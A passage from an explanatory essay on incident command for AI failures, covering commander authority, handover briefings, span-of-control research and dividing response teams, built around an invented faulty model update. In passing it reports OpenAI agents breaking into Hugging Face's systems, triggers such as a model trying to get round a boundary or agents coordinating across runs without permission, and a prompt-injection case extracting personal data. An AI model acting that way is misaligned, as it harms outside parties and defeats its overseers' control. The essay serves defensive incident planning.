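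Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026), by a consultant who led incident management at Slack, defends the commander's role, though not in reply to Maguire. It accepts that a commander can be overloaded and recommends splitting the job, so that the commander deals with everyone outside the technical investigation and a technical lead puts together what the experts know. The consultant recalls outages in which experts from six teams each reported that their own service was healthy while customers still couldn't pay. The fault lay between the services, and finding it meant comparing the six reports for contradictions. If a technical lead took 5 of the 11 requests an hour in the model above, the wait for the commander would fall from 55 minutes to 5.

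Great Circle also thinks engineers are right to break away into small groups, and would give each group a name, a leader and a channel that others can read. Maguire similarly recommended helping groups to split off while keeping them connected to the main response, so they disagree less than her opening slide suggests. They still differ over how much should depend on one person.

No study has settled this, and everyone involved has had a commercial interest. Great Circle sells advice on incident management, PagerDuty sells incident software, and Maguire went on to lead research at Jeli, which was turning her findings into a product.

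A commander is probably worth having for the misplaced decimal point. Much of the work is persuading four sellers to act and tracking which of them have, and because the fault does its damage over days, a five-minute wait for a decision hardly matters. But if an agent is breaking into another company's systems, the engineer who sees it should be able to stop it without asking anyone.

### What an AI commander must be able to decide

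At an AI developer, the commander needs recognised authority to make at least five decisions without asking permission. Otherwise, the commander can only lead discussions. The table lists these decisions beside those that OpenAI promised in August 2026 to assign more clearly.

| Decision | In the invented example | OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a service | Switch off the model for some or all customers | Pausing or ending the affected activity |
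| Restore an earlier version | Bring back last week's model | No separate entry |
| Restrict a feature | Stop accepting long documents | Isolating systems and other containment measures |
| Warn customers | Tell deployers to check figures by hand | Coordinating notices to affected parties |
| Approve restoration | Let the corrected update go out | Approving restoration |

For a faulty update, bringing back the old version is usually the best of these options. A pause would take the model away from all 10,000 deployers because of an error that occurs in one request in 500, and only when the request involves copying figures. A warning takes little work and leaves deployers free to choose, but lawyers and press officers will want to read it first, and their review may take longer than the repair. Someone other than the engineers who wrote the repair should approve restoration, since those engineers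 are the most likely to believe it works.

A commander at one of the deployers has fewer options. The online shop can switch off its refund agent and warn its own customers, but it may not be able to restore the old model.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing safety incident plan. The procedure's triggers are graded by severity and include a model trying to get round a boundary and agents coordinating across separate runs without permission. OpenAI also said it would specify which teams must take part in a response. Much of this was still in development when the company published its plans.

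The arrangements for pausing a test are more concrete. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the test themselves. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring software flagging something, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the test. A dangerous test could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

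This avoids Maguire's bottleneck, because the decision to stop does not have to wait for a commander. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff let the run continue after the 27 June alert, so the new duty to pause may matter more than the earlier warning.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, released its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) because, as *Defending AI Systems* (2025) explains, companies did not design their traditional procedures for agents that can act without supervision. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* describes an attacker who hides instructions in the text given to a customer-service chatbot and gets personal data out of a connected database. CoSAI says that responses to such incidents often stall because nobody has clear authority across the organisations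 involved, and it proposes dividing accountability into five layers. That should help determine who was at fault afterwards, but responders also need to know during the incident who may disconnect the database.

Japan's AI Safety Institute is more worried about companies switching off too much. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) rates an organisation on observability, which is how well it can see what an AI system is doing and why, and controllability, which is how well it can limit the damage. An organisation with good controllability but poor observability cannot find the cause, so it tends to do more than it needs to, perhaps by suspending the whole system. The developer in the example is in roughly this position on Tuesday morning. It can withdraw the update from its own service within an hour, but it doesn't yet know what is wrong with the update.

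In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, warns in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) that understanding an AI failure can take weeks. The guidebook recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan, written before the system is deployed, for what to do with it during those weeks. It also treats who decides during an incident as a separate question from who is accountable for the response.

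In-Q-Tel analysed 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 per cent involved no attacker. The sample ends before ChatGPT's release and includes only incidents that reached the media, so the share may be different now. Still, a company that leaves its AI incidents entirely to the security team may be preparing for attacks, the less common kind. *AI Incident Response*, from the American standards agency NIST, proposes separate guidance for attacks on AI and for misuse and malfunction.

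Under ICS, the head of an agency can set out what a commander may do in a delegation of authority, ideally in writing. FEMA recommends that it cover legal and financial limits, reporting duties and the agency's priorities. FEMA's *Delegation of Authority* makes clear that the head of the agency delegates authority but remains ultimately responsible for the incident, a distinction Brennen also draws.

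An AI developer's chief executive could write a one-page authorisation allowing any trained commander to restore an earlier version, restrict a feature or warn customers, and to pause the whole service for up to an hour. A longer pause would need the chief executive's agreement. PagerDuty gives its commanders more authority. During an incident they outrank even the chief executive, and an executive who tries to overrule one is asked, "Do you wish to take command?" An executive who says no has to stop interrupting. PagerDuty admits that this depends on executives agreeing beforehand and might not work elsewhere. At a company that earns most of its money from one family of models, the rule seems unlikely to survive a proposal to switch them all off, and a written limit on the commander's authority is more likely to hold.

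### Transfer of command, step by step

If the response runs from Monday evening to Thursday evening, command would pass through six 12-hour shifts and five handovers, even if nothing else changed.

FEMA's reasons for handing over command include fatigue, a change in the incident's complexity, a personal emergency, an order from the head of the agency, and a law that requires another agency to take command. A more qualified person who arrives doesn't have to take over. They can leave the commander in place and monitor the response, or ask for someone even more experienced. In the example, a good time to hand over would be Tuesday afternoon, when the developer realises that the fault has reached customers of two cloud providers. The job now involves ringing senior people at other companies, and the on-call engineer who declared the incident may not be the best person to do that, even if they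 are an excellent engineer.

The organisation with primary responsibility for the incident chooses the commander, according to FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic*. PagerDuty's commanders can appoint a deputy, who must be fully qualified to take over. The developer should avoid choosing the one engineer who understands the decimal bug, because that engineer has the best chance of fixing it and would be busy commanding.

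Handing over command is easier when the successor has already been listening for a while. Maguire's article describes studies of NASA's space shuttle mission control, where staff coming on duty could follow the controllers' conversations and catch up without interrupting them. An AI company can get much of the same benefit by letting the next commander read the incident channel for half an hour before taking over.

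FEMA wants a full handover briefing, face to face if possible, with a written record. It should cover the current situation, objectives and priorities, the organisation, who is assigned to what, what help is on its way, facilities, the communications plan, the outlook and any concerns, and introductions to the senior staff. Google's commanders keep a shared document throughout the incident, so most of the briefing should already be written down. Commanders at an AI developer should add what they are authorised to decide and which requests to other companies are still unanswered.

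Command must change hands at an exact point, or each person may think the other is in charge. At Google, the outgoing commander asks, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call, still in command, until the successor has firmly agreed.

At PagerDuty, the outgoing commander tells everyone on the call about the change of command, and the new commander then introduces themselves by name. FEMA also calls for the date and time the change takes effect. The developer's announcement must also reach its customer-support staff and its contacts at the cloud providers. Otherwise, provider B will call the previous commander, who is now off duty, to report that it is ready.

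Here is a briefing for a handover at six o'clock on Tuesday evening. The details are as invented as the rest of the example.

> **Misplaced decimal points: handover, Tuesday 18:00**
>
> The new version gets about one figure in 500 wrong when it copies from long documents. It made 41 errors in 20,000 requests in our tests, and a hospital, a lender and an online shop have reported mistakes. Our 4,000 direct customers went back to the old version at 17:00. The 4,000 customers of providers A and B still have the new one, and are probably getting about 33 wrong figures an hour between them. Provider C's 2,000 customers never received it, and C has agreed not to install it tomorrow. We need to get A and B back to the old version tonight, and then find out who acted on a wrong figure. A expects to finish switching back at 21:00. B has had our request since 16:10 and has not replied. Priya leads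 the technical work and Tom handles customers and the press. Both are staying until 22:00, and their replacements know. You can restore the old version, restrict use or warn customers without asking, but a pause of more than an hour needs the chief executive's approval. On the cloud platforms we can only make requests. Some customers resell the model, and we have no list of their customers. The hospital is checking doses by hand but has not yet checked Tuesday morning's. If B has not replied by 19:00, you should ring its duty manager. If a second hospital reports a wrong dose, you should warn every medical customer immediately, even if the lawyers have not finished with the notice.

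The figure of 33 errors an hour uses the earlier assumption of 100 relevant requests per deployer per day, which gives 4,000 × 100 ÷ 500 = 800 errors a day. This rate is a reason for the new commander to follow up with provider B before doing anything else. The new commander should then repeat the main points back, because a person can listen to the whole handover and still think that provider C has the faulty version.

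### What hospitals have learned about handovers

The last paragraph of the briefing and the habit of repeating it back come from medicine, which has better evidence on handovers than the software industry does. Starmer and colleagues tested a method called I-PASS among junior doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014). The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over summarises what they have heard.

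The researchers compared 10,740 patient admissions from before and after the hospitals introduced the programme.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable injuries from care | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Injuries from care that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | No significant change |

The spoken handovers took almost exactly as long as before, about two and a half minutes per patient. This is relevant to AI incidents because a tired commander might object that there is no time for a checklist.

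The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so other improvements made over the same period could explain some of the fall. The steady rate of unpreventable injuries makes it less likely that the later patients were simply less ill. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. I-PASS also included workshops, role-play and feedback from senior doctors who watched handovers, all of which a company would miss if it only copied the five letters onto a form.

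Handing over an AI incident also differs from handing over patients on a children's ward. Junior doctors hand over many patients every day to colleagues with the same training, and they know roughly what kinds of things go wrong. An AI commander may hand over an unfamiliar problem once a year. The doctors' main difficulty is passing on what they know, whereas on Tuesday evening nobody at the developer knows which resellers' customers have the faulty model, and a better briefing can't supply that information. It would therefore be wrong to expect 23 per cent fewer mistakes, but the study does make it more plausible that, with practice, less information is lost in a structured briefing than in an improvised one.

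### Handing over to another organisation

Both commanders in the sample briefing work for the developer and get their authority from the same chief executive. Suppose instead that the developer's commander wants provider B to take charge of restoring the old model on B's platform. The commander can send B the whole briefing, but B's own managers have to give B's engineer authority over B's computers, because the developer never had that authority.

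In ICS, a commander's authority comes from laws and agency policies or from a delegation by the responsible official, according to FEMA's *Scope of Authority*. An incident outside the commander's jurisdiction requires a delegation, according to FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview*. In the fire service, the official across the county line can usually provide one. The developer's chief executive cannot delegate authority over a cloud provider beyond what their contract allows. Agreeing to help does not give B's engineer the right to see the developer's records or to tell provider A what to do.

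In a handover between companies, one company briefs the other and asks it to act, and the other appoints its own commander. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face in July to cancel stolen credentials, neither company took command of the other's response.

The developer may think it has handed the job over while B thinks it has only received information. Google's rule about waiting for a firm answer is even more useful here than inside one company. The developer should ask B who has accepted the task and when they expect to finish, and keep the task on its own list until B replies.

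In American disasters, the federal government generally doesn't take over command, even from a small town. FEMA's *Incident Management Handbook* (2017) says that FEMA does not assume responsibility for local incident command, but organises federal help for the people who have it. To run the response to an AI fault, a government would need legal power over the companies concerned, and a developer's commander cannot create that power by announcing on a call that an official is now in charge. If the law gave an agency that power, the agency could take command whether or not the commander agreed, but it would still need the developer's engineers to restore the old model.

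## Using the span-of-control rule to size the response

At six o'clock on Tuesday evening, the commander in the invented example is dealing with a technical lead, a customer lead, three cloud providers and 10,000 deployers, many of whom may have acted on a wrong figure. The commander can calculate how many supervisors the response needs from the ICS range of three to seven subordinates per supervisor, with five preferred. This calculation works well for a response team but badly for 10,000 companies, and there is less evidence for five than its place in ICS doctrine suggests.

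### Why one person can supervise only a few others

A supervisor has to follow what each team is doing, answer its questions and notice when it gets into trouble, and nobody can do that for very many teams at once. Each extra team also adds work beyond answering its own questions, because teams affect one another. For example, the supervisor has to notice if one team is restoring the old model while another is telling customers that the new one is fine.

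V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to count these links in a 1933 paper, reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937). In his example, Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He also deals with each while the other is listening, which Graicunas counted as two more because people behave differently in company. Finally, Dick and Harry have opinions of each other, and Tom must remember both when he asks them to work together, which brings the total to six relationships for two subordinates.

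For *n* subordinates, the count has three parts:

- *n* direct relationships, one with each subordinate.
- *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships, because each subordinate has an opinion of each of the others.
- *n*(2^(*n* − 1) − 1) group relationships. Each subordinate has *n* − 1 colleagues, and there are 2^(*n* − 1) − 1 ways to choose which of them are also in the room, leaving out the case where nobody is.

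The total is *n*(2^(*n* − 1) + *n* − 1), which gives 100 relationships for five subordinates and 490 for seven.

Graicunas argued for a limit without observing supervisors at work to measure it. His formula counts a daily quarrel between two teams and a meeting that never happens as equal burdens. *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972), a review from the US Army War College, similarly objects that the theory leaves out how often the relationships arise and how serious they are.

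The total also depends heavily on what one counts. Graicunas's tables include a smaller count, in which each pair and each group appears only once, and a still smaller one that leaves out groups of three or more.

| Subordinates | Largest count | Each pair and group once | Individuals and pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 44 | 21 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 41 | 15 |
| 7 | 490 | 148 | 28 |
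| 12 | 24,708 | 4,161 | 78 |

Going from five subordinates to seven makes the supervisor's job almost five times as complicated by the largest count, but less than twice as complicated by the smallest. None of the columns has a point where the job becomes impossible, so Graicunas supposed that a supervisor could watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates. His conclusion that the limit should be five and "most probably, only four" more or less repeats that assumption.

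His exception to the rule may be more useful than the formula. He thought a supervisor could manage more people if their work did not overlap. A British general commanding a division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. By the same reasoning, the commander of a response to an AI failure could supervise many people phoning customers, but fewer teams investigating one fault from different angles.

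### How many supervisors a response needs

Suppose a response has *N* working teams and each supervisor can take *s* of them. At the start, none of the *N* teams has a boss. Appointing one supervisor over *s* teams reduces the number without a boss by *s* − 1, because *s* teams now have one and the new supervisor does not. Further appointments do the same, with supervisors taking charge of other supervisors, until only the commander has no boss. That takes

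(*N* − 1) / (*s* − 1)

appointments, rounded up, including the commander.

The number of levels is the number of times one must divide *N* by *s* to reach one person. This is the logarithm of *N* to base *s*, or log_*s* *N*, again rounded up.

With 125 teams and a span of five, 25 supervisors lead the teams, five more lead those supervisors, and one commander leads the five. That makes 31 supervisors in three levels, which matches the formula (124 ÷ 4 = 31). Emery (2007), a battalion chief in Washington state, used the same example in *The Ten Command-ments of Intelligent & Safe Fireground Operations* to persuade fire officers that they never need to exceed a span of five. Even with only two firefighters per team, Emery pointed out, the commander would have 250 people at work while talking to five. A fourth level of supervisors would allow 625 teams.

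Actual headcounts rarely divide so evenly, and rounding up at every level adds a few people. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) calculates that an organisation with 600 workers needs 202 supervisors at a span of four, where the formula gives 200. At a span of five it needs 150 and has one fewer level. The next table also rounds up at every level.

| Teams or organisations | Span | Supervisors | Levels |
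|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| 125 | 7 | 22 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2,501 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 1,670 | 5 |

If the developer put all 10,000 deployers under its commander, it would need about 2,500 supervisors at a span of five, or one for every four deployers. Running the response day and night in 12-hour shifts would double that to 5,000 people. A span of seven would still require about 1,670 supervisors per shift. With only two levels of supervision, the commander would have to supervise 100 people, each of whom supervised 100 deployers.

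A developer can use the span-of-control rule to size a response team, but not to take direct command of every company that uses its model. Those deployers have not agreed to take its orders, which is a worse problem than finding 5,000 spare managers.

Most deployers need information from the developer, not supervision. At a fire, the staging area manager looks after the place where crews wait for an assignment. Emery explained that this person can have a hundred teams in staging, because the job is to record who has arrived, when they left and where they went. Somebody else directs their work. A developer could similarly have a small team record which customers it has warned, which have replied and which have switched back.

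So *N* should be the number of teams doing the work, not the number of organisations the fault has reached. Suppose the developer sends all 10,000 deployers the same notice, and one in twenty replies with a question. If each support worker can answer six questions an hour, ten of them can deal with the 500 replies in a little over eight hours. Those ten people need a couple of supervisors. If twice as many deployers sent twice as many replies, the developer could hire ten more support workers without rebuilding the whole chain of command.

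If the entire response, including customer support, needs 12 teams, then at a span of five the formula gives 11 ÷ 4 = 2.75, so the developer needs three supervisors, including the commander. Two supervisors lead five teams each, and the commander leads those two supervisors and the remaining two teams. At a fire, it is normal for a commander to lead both teams and other supervisors. In one of Emery's examples, the commander directly supervises a fire engine, a ladder truck, the staging area manager and another supervisor who has their own crews. Two shifts would need six trained people, which seems realistic for a large developer.

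If five teams report to the commander and a sixth arrives, the commander can put three of the six under a new supervisor. That leaves the commander with four direct reports and room for one more.

### Where the number came from

In 1921 Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, drew on military history and his own career to argue that the average brain works best when handling "from three to six other brains". He thought a leader near the top of an organisation should have about three subordinates and one near the bottom about six, because people lower down have less responsibility. As a warning, he described a politician who took over the munitions ministry, let 17 subordinates report directly to him and nearly died of overwork.

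Graicunas quoted Hamilton at length. Lyndall Urwick, a British management writer who co-edited the book that reprinted Graicunas's paper, turned the idea into a rule that nobody can directly supervise more than five or six people "whose work interlocks". People quoting the rule can easily leave out the qualification about interlocking work. Luther Gulick, Urwick's co-editor, was more cautious and wrote in the same book that nobody had studied the matter well enough to give a final answer.

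Psychology seemed to support the number. Graicunas noted that most people can repeat back about six digits after hearing them once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that human attention has a capacity of seven items, give or take two. Other researchers found that groups of five were the most cohesive, and management consultants settled on five subordinates.

Ford, Mullen and Christ (1998), in *Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon*, a study for the US Army Research Institute, objected that this "rule of five" depends on outmoded ideas about how people process information. Research from the late 1970s onwards had shown that people can get around these limits when tasks are similar, procedures are standard and communication is clear. Supervising a team is also not much like remembering digits, because a supervisor can write things down.

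Exactly how the number got into ICS is hard to establish. FEMA bases its range of three to seven on "experience" and cites no experiment. Stambler and Barbera (2011), in *Engineering the Incident Command and Multiagency Coordination Systems*, reconstructed the history of ICS from documents and interviews, partly because little about the original research was widely available. The Californian fire agencies probably took the number from armies and management textbooks, since their range is so close to Hamilton's. If so, firefighters have had half a century to find out whether it works for them, and their experience is some evidence, though they have had little reason to try a span of 12 and compare.

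### What researchers have measured

Successful companies have often ignored the rule. Rogers reported a 1951 survey of 141 American companies in which the typical president had eight or nine direct subordinates. In 63 of the 100 largest companies, the president had more than seven. But presidents seldom have to decide within five minutes, and the survey did not show that they managed their subordinates well.

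Meier and Bohte described Joan Woodward's study of over 200 British industrial firms, in which chief executives had a median of six subordinates, while supervisors on the floor of mass-production factories averaged 50 and sometimes had 90. Fifty people doing the same job on an assembly line need fewer decisions from their supervisor than five department heads need from theirs.

Meier and Bohte's study is one of the few to connect spans with results. They used four years of data from 678 Texas school districts. The average district had 13.8 teachers per school administrator and 2.4 school administrators per central-office administrator, so it was outside the ICS range at both levels. After controlling for class size, teachers' pay and experience, spending, and pupils' race and poverty, they found that districts with wider spans had slightly better test scores. Having five more teachers per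 administrator was associated with scores about half a point higher.

This is mild evidence against a universal limit of five. The effect is small, and the researchers compared existing districts without changing anyone's span, so the result may arise because well-run districts need fewer administrators. They also calculated spans by dividing the number of staff in one group by the number in another, which doesn't show who reported to whom. And teachers spend most of the day in separate classrooms doing work they know well, which is very different from responding to an emergency.

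The districts did, however, adjust their spans in ways that would make sense in an emergency. Schools with a greater mix of jobs or higher teacher turnover had fewer teachers per administrator, while schools with more experienced teachers had wider spans. An AI developer that borrows staff from five departments during an incident has a varied group with little shared experience, so it should probably start with a narrow span.

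Other studies link very wide spans to worse outcomes. *Communication Skills and Transformational Leadership Style of First-Line Nurse Managers*, a study of nursing, cites research by Gittell in which groups with an average span of 34 performed worse than groups with an average of nine. In *School principals’ span of control and its cross-sectional associations*, a survey of 2,045 principals, those with up to 22 employees generally reported fewer difficulties, such as conflicting demands and a lack of resources, than those with more. The differences were small, and the survey could not show that the number of employees caused them. These results are reasons to avoid a span of 30, but they don't help anyone choose between five and eight, because even the narrower groups were wider than ICS recommends.

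Soldiers are a closer comparison. Ford and colleagues interviewed 55 US Army officers about operations they had taken part in, 44 of them about combat missions. Five of these officers had commanded brigades, with between six and 11 units reporting to each, and only one, who had nine, thought the number had made the job harder. Commanders of supply and repair units complained more. Two out of three commanders of forward support battalions, each responsible for 12 units, said the number was a hindrance.

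Three other support commanders had no trouble commanding seven units but struggled with the number of units they had to supply. In an AI incident, counting subordinates would miss most of a customer team's work, since the team might have only five people but 10,000 deployers to serve.

The officers also rated how much different factors had helped or hindered them, from +3 (much easier) to −3 (much harder). They rated experience of working together as the most helpful, at +1.88, and the complexity of the situation, which included unclear information and difficult terrain, as the most harmful, at −1.68. The structure of the organisation, including the number of units, scored +0.83. This surprised the researchers because traditional theory treats the number of subordinates as the main problem.

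The commanders judged their own performance, and 41 of the 44 combat missions were training exercises. Nobody ran the same exercise with fewer units to see whether it went better. Still, if a commander can handle nine units in a simulated battle, seven is unlikely to be a fixed limit of the human brain.

In mathematical models, the best span of control can be almost anything, depending on the assumed cost of supervision. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of work on organisations and incentives, describes some cost assumptions under which no manager should have more than two subordinates, and others under which everybody should report to one boss. Under a third set, a uniform span across the organisation is best or close to it, which gives some support to a simple rule like ICS's. In one model, the best span narrows as conditions become less stable.

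*A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations* (2019) finds spans of three to 20, depending on the level, for organisations in which the bottom level does nearly all the productive work. *Calibrating Coupling for Collaboration with Kuramoto* (2023) models a team as people trying to keep in step with one another. Its spans are wider than Graicunas's if the leader leaves subordinates to sort out their own dealings.

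### The Dutch fire simulations

Experiments on emergency command are rare, and one of the most useful comes from the Netherlands. After a major chemical fire at Moerdijk, the Dutch fire service realised that its officers did not follow the command structure in its training materials. Crews at large fires often started work before anyone gave them an order. In *Situational incident command in the Fire Service*, Hazebroek, van 't Padje and colleagues (2015) investigated whether this was poor discipline or a sensible response to a bad structure.

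They compared three types of command:

- In hierarchical command, one officer is in charge and crews follow orders and standard procedures.
- In specialist command, the person with the most relevant knowledge leads, whatever their rank.
- In "swarming", crews largely manage themselves and decide where they can be useful.

Each test group had eight crew commanders, two fire officers, one senior officer and a hazardous materials adviser who supervised nobody. The participants used joysticks to walk through a virtual incident and gave orders to simulated firefighters. Each group used one type of command all day, in three different incidents. The researchers tested every type twice in every incident, for 18 runs in all.

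| Incident | Type expected to do best | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: a warehouse fire threatening the building next door | Hierarchical | Swarming protected the neighbouring building fastest |
| Complicated: a fire at a plant making ethylene oxide, a dangerous chemical | Specialist | Only a specialist group fully understood the danger |
| Complex: a fire and explosion in a building with a drug laboratory and many victims | Swarming | Swarming crews rescued all the victims in time |

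Hierarchical command did badly in the complex incident because the officers tried to get a complete picture before giving orders, and the incident kept changing before they had one. Crews stood idle in the meantime, and on a few occasions in these tests, reinforcements waited 20 to 30 minutes for instructions while the crews at the scene urgently needed them.

If the two fire officers divided the crews equally, each supervised four, and the senior officer supervised only two. There were still long delays, even though nobody supervised more than five. A small span does not prevent a bottleneck if every order has to come from the top.

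But the study did not test whether five is the right span of control. Every group had the same number of crews and officers, and the researchers changed only who made the decisions, so they could not have found out whether three crews per officer would have been better than four, or eight much worse.

Eighteen runs is also a very small sample. In the simple incident, the results from one test day were incomplete and the simulator crashed on another. One swarming group also did well in the chemical fire, putting it out and dealing with the toxic cloud. The hierarchical groups had to follow a purer form of hierarchy than Dutch officers use at real fires, which probably made hierarchical command look worse. Hazebroek and colleagues concluded that the fire service does better when it matches the type of command to the incident. Their results only partly support this, because hierarchical command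 did not win even in the simple incident, where they expected it to.

The participants mostly preferred the hierarchical and specialist types, even in the complex incident, where swarming got the best results. Many crew commanders thought swarming was less safe, and they may have been right, since a simulator can't show how many firefighters would have been hurt.

An AI developer should consider what supervisors must approve as well as how many teams they have, because a supervisor who insists on approving everything will be slow even with four teams. Teams could have standing permission to take actions they can reverse within minutes, such as switching off one feature for one customer.

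### Choosing a span for an AI incident

FEMA's figure of five subordinates per supervisor is only a guideline. FEMA says the type of incident, the task, the hazards and the distances involved can change the number, but it does not give a number for each combination. Here is one way to apply these factors to AI.

| Factor | Reasons for a narrower span | Reasons for a wider span |
|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | Nobody knows the cause | The cause is known and the repair has worked before |
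| Task | Teams depend on one another's findings | People are making similar calls from one script |
| Hazard | A mistake could cause permanent harm | The team can quickly undo a mistake |
| Distance | Teams work for different companies and keep separate records | Everyone shares one call and one log |

Hazard is the factor that differs most between firefighting and AI incidents. Emery wanted a strict limit of five largely so that supervisors would always know which crew was in which part of a burning building, and who was on a floor if it collapsed. The developer's engineers work at desks, so the commander doesn't need to track their location in the same way, which removes one of the better reasons for a narrow span. But the people in danger are elsewhere, perhaps in a hospital that is still using the faulty model. A supervisor should therefore have fewer teams when the teams' work could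 affect patients, even if the engineers themselves are safe.

The army officers found command easier when they could often meet their subordinates face to face, and harder when units were spread over a large area. A video call removes much of that difficulty for engineers in different cities, but it helps less when they work for different companies and may be unable to open one another's logs.

*Expanded span of control, leadership and management performance, work-related stress* describes a 21-item tool from the Ottawa Hospital for assessing a nursing manager's workload. Besides the number of staff, it covers how experienced and independent they are, how unpredictable the ward is, and how often things go wrong. A developer could write a much shorter version for incident supervisors.

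The simplest thing to measure is probably how often each team needs a decision. In the earlier queueing example, where a request took five minutes on average to settle, the commander could receive at most eight an hour if the average wait was to stay within ten minutes. If each team makes *r* requests an hour, the largest workable span is 8/*r* teams.

| How often each team needs a decision | Largest span |
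|---|---|
| Every half-hour | 4 |
| Every hour | 8 |
| Every four hours | 32 |

A span of five is about right when each team needs a decision every 37 or 38 minutes. That interval seems plausible for engineers investigating a fault, but the estimate is rough. The five-minute average is a guess, and the model leaves out conflicts between teams, which may cause two teams to need the supervisor at the same moment.

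The model also helps to explain Emery's insistence on arranging supervisors before anyone needs them. Suppose a commander has five teams, which wait an average of ten minutes for a decision. If the fault gets worse and every team needs 40 per cent more decisions, the wait rises to 70 minutes. With four teams, the same change would raise it from under six minutes to about 15. A commander who starts with exactly as many teams as one person can handle has no spare capacity for a surge in decisions, and most incidents that need a commander include at least one surge.

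In the decimal-point incident, a supervisor could reasonably start with four investigating teams while the cause is unknown, and take on six or seven once the teams are only restoring the old model. If 20 people are calling deployers to read them the same warning, and each caller needs help once every two and a half hours, one supervisor can look after all of them. A strict limit of five would require five supervisors. But if the callers start to find patients who have received a wrong dose, each call may need a decision within minutes, and the supervisor should ask for help and split the callers into groups of four or five.

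## Dividing the work among teams

The commander can use a span of five to estimate how many leaders to appoint, but still has to decide what each one will be in charge of. A developer might divide the work by cloud provider or by job, such as finding the bug or warning customers. A poor choice can leave two teams undoing each other's work even if nobody supervises more than five people.

### Areas, jobs and branches

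ICS has two basic kinds of team. A division does all the work within one geographic area. At a wildfire, Division A might have the left flank and Division B the right. A group does one job wherever the incident requires it, such as protecting houses all along the edge of the fire. Divisions and groups are at the same level of the organization, so a response can use both.

When there are too many divisions and groups for one person to supervise, the response adds branches. Each branch is responsible for a major part of the operation, which FEMA lets a commander define by function, area or jurisdiction. One branch could therefore contain three divisions while another contains two groups.

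According to FEMA's *Incident Management Handbook*, the agency usually divides work by function alone in the smallest of its three levels of incident, and by both function and area in the larger two. It rarely divides work by area alone. When it uses both, a division supervisor may have hardly any staff, because most people working in the area take direction from the leader of their particular job.

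FEMA mainly delivers federal aid, so its practices offer little guidance on fighting fires. But getting help to thousands of separate households is fairly similar to what a developer has to do for its deployers.

### What to divide in an AI incident

In an AI incident, a hosting platform is the closest equivalent to a geographic area. FEMA usually draws its boundaries along existing state and county lines so that officials at each level can coordinate, and the same reasoning supports having one team for each company that runs the model. The team for cloud provider B, for example, would know which version the provider has installed, whom to call there and when the provider expects to finish.

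The companies also have different tools. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggested that a deployer might switch off an affected application, while a model provider might cut off access, stop customers from training the model further or return to an earlier version. They also wanted response plans to include clear handoffs between the two. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, though this advice would be sensible whoever gave it.

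The weakness of dividing teams by platform is that the fault may lie outside the platform. In July 2026, customers using Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock found that their bills had gone up. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) traced the problem to LiteLLM, the authors' own company's software, which passes requests between customers and AI services. Two versions had stopped Claude from reusing stored text properly, and daily spending had doubled or tripled for the customer teams that complained. A response team assigned to Amazon's platform would have seen the higher bills, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic had caused them.

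Dividing the work by function gives separate teams diagnosis, containment, customer notices and evidence. The best argument for this is that containment often doesn't need to wait for a diagnosis. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of the serious incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 per cent by changing code. They dealt with 15.2 per cent by rolling back to an earlier version or setting, and many others with improvised measures such as limiting one customer's requests.

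The study also shows why responders shouldn't create a team for each symptom, because the same symptom can have different causes. Gibberish, for example, can come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse. Of the incidents reported by people rather than monitoring software, 14.3 per cent had to move from one team to another. All the data came from one company in the early years of these services, so the percentages may have changed.

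A developer could instead divide the work by type of harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) uses NIST's split between attacks on AI and misuse or malfunction, two categories that call for different specialists. But a single incident can fall into both. The July break-in began as a malfunction at OpenAI, and Hugging Face experienced it as a cyberattack.

For the misplaced decimal points, it would be more useful to have separate teams for wrong doses, wrong loan decisions and wrong refunds, because a pharmacist will think of questions about a dose that an engineer won't. But if the medical, lending and payments teams each tried to find the cause, all three would be looking for the same bug. They should help the people affected and leave investigating the model to someone else.

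### When teams cannot work apart

The span-of-control rule works best when teams can work mostly independently. Crews on opposite flanks of a fire may be miles apart. A change in the wind can affect both, but spraying water on the left flank rarely changes what the crew on the right should do next.

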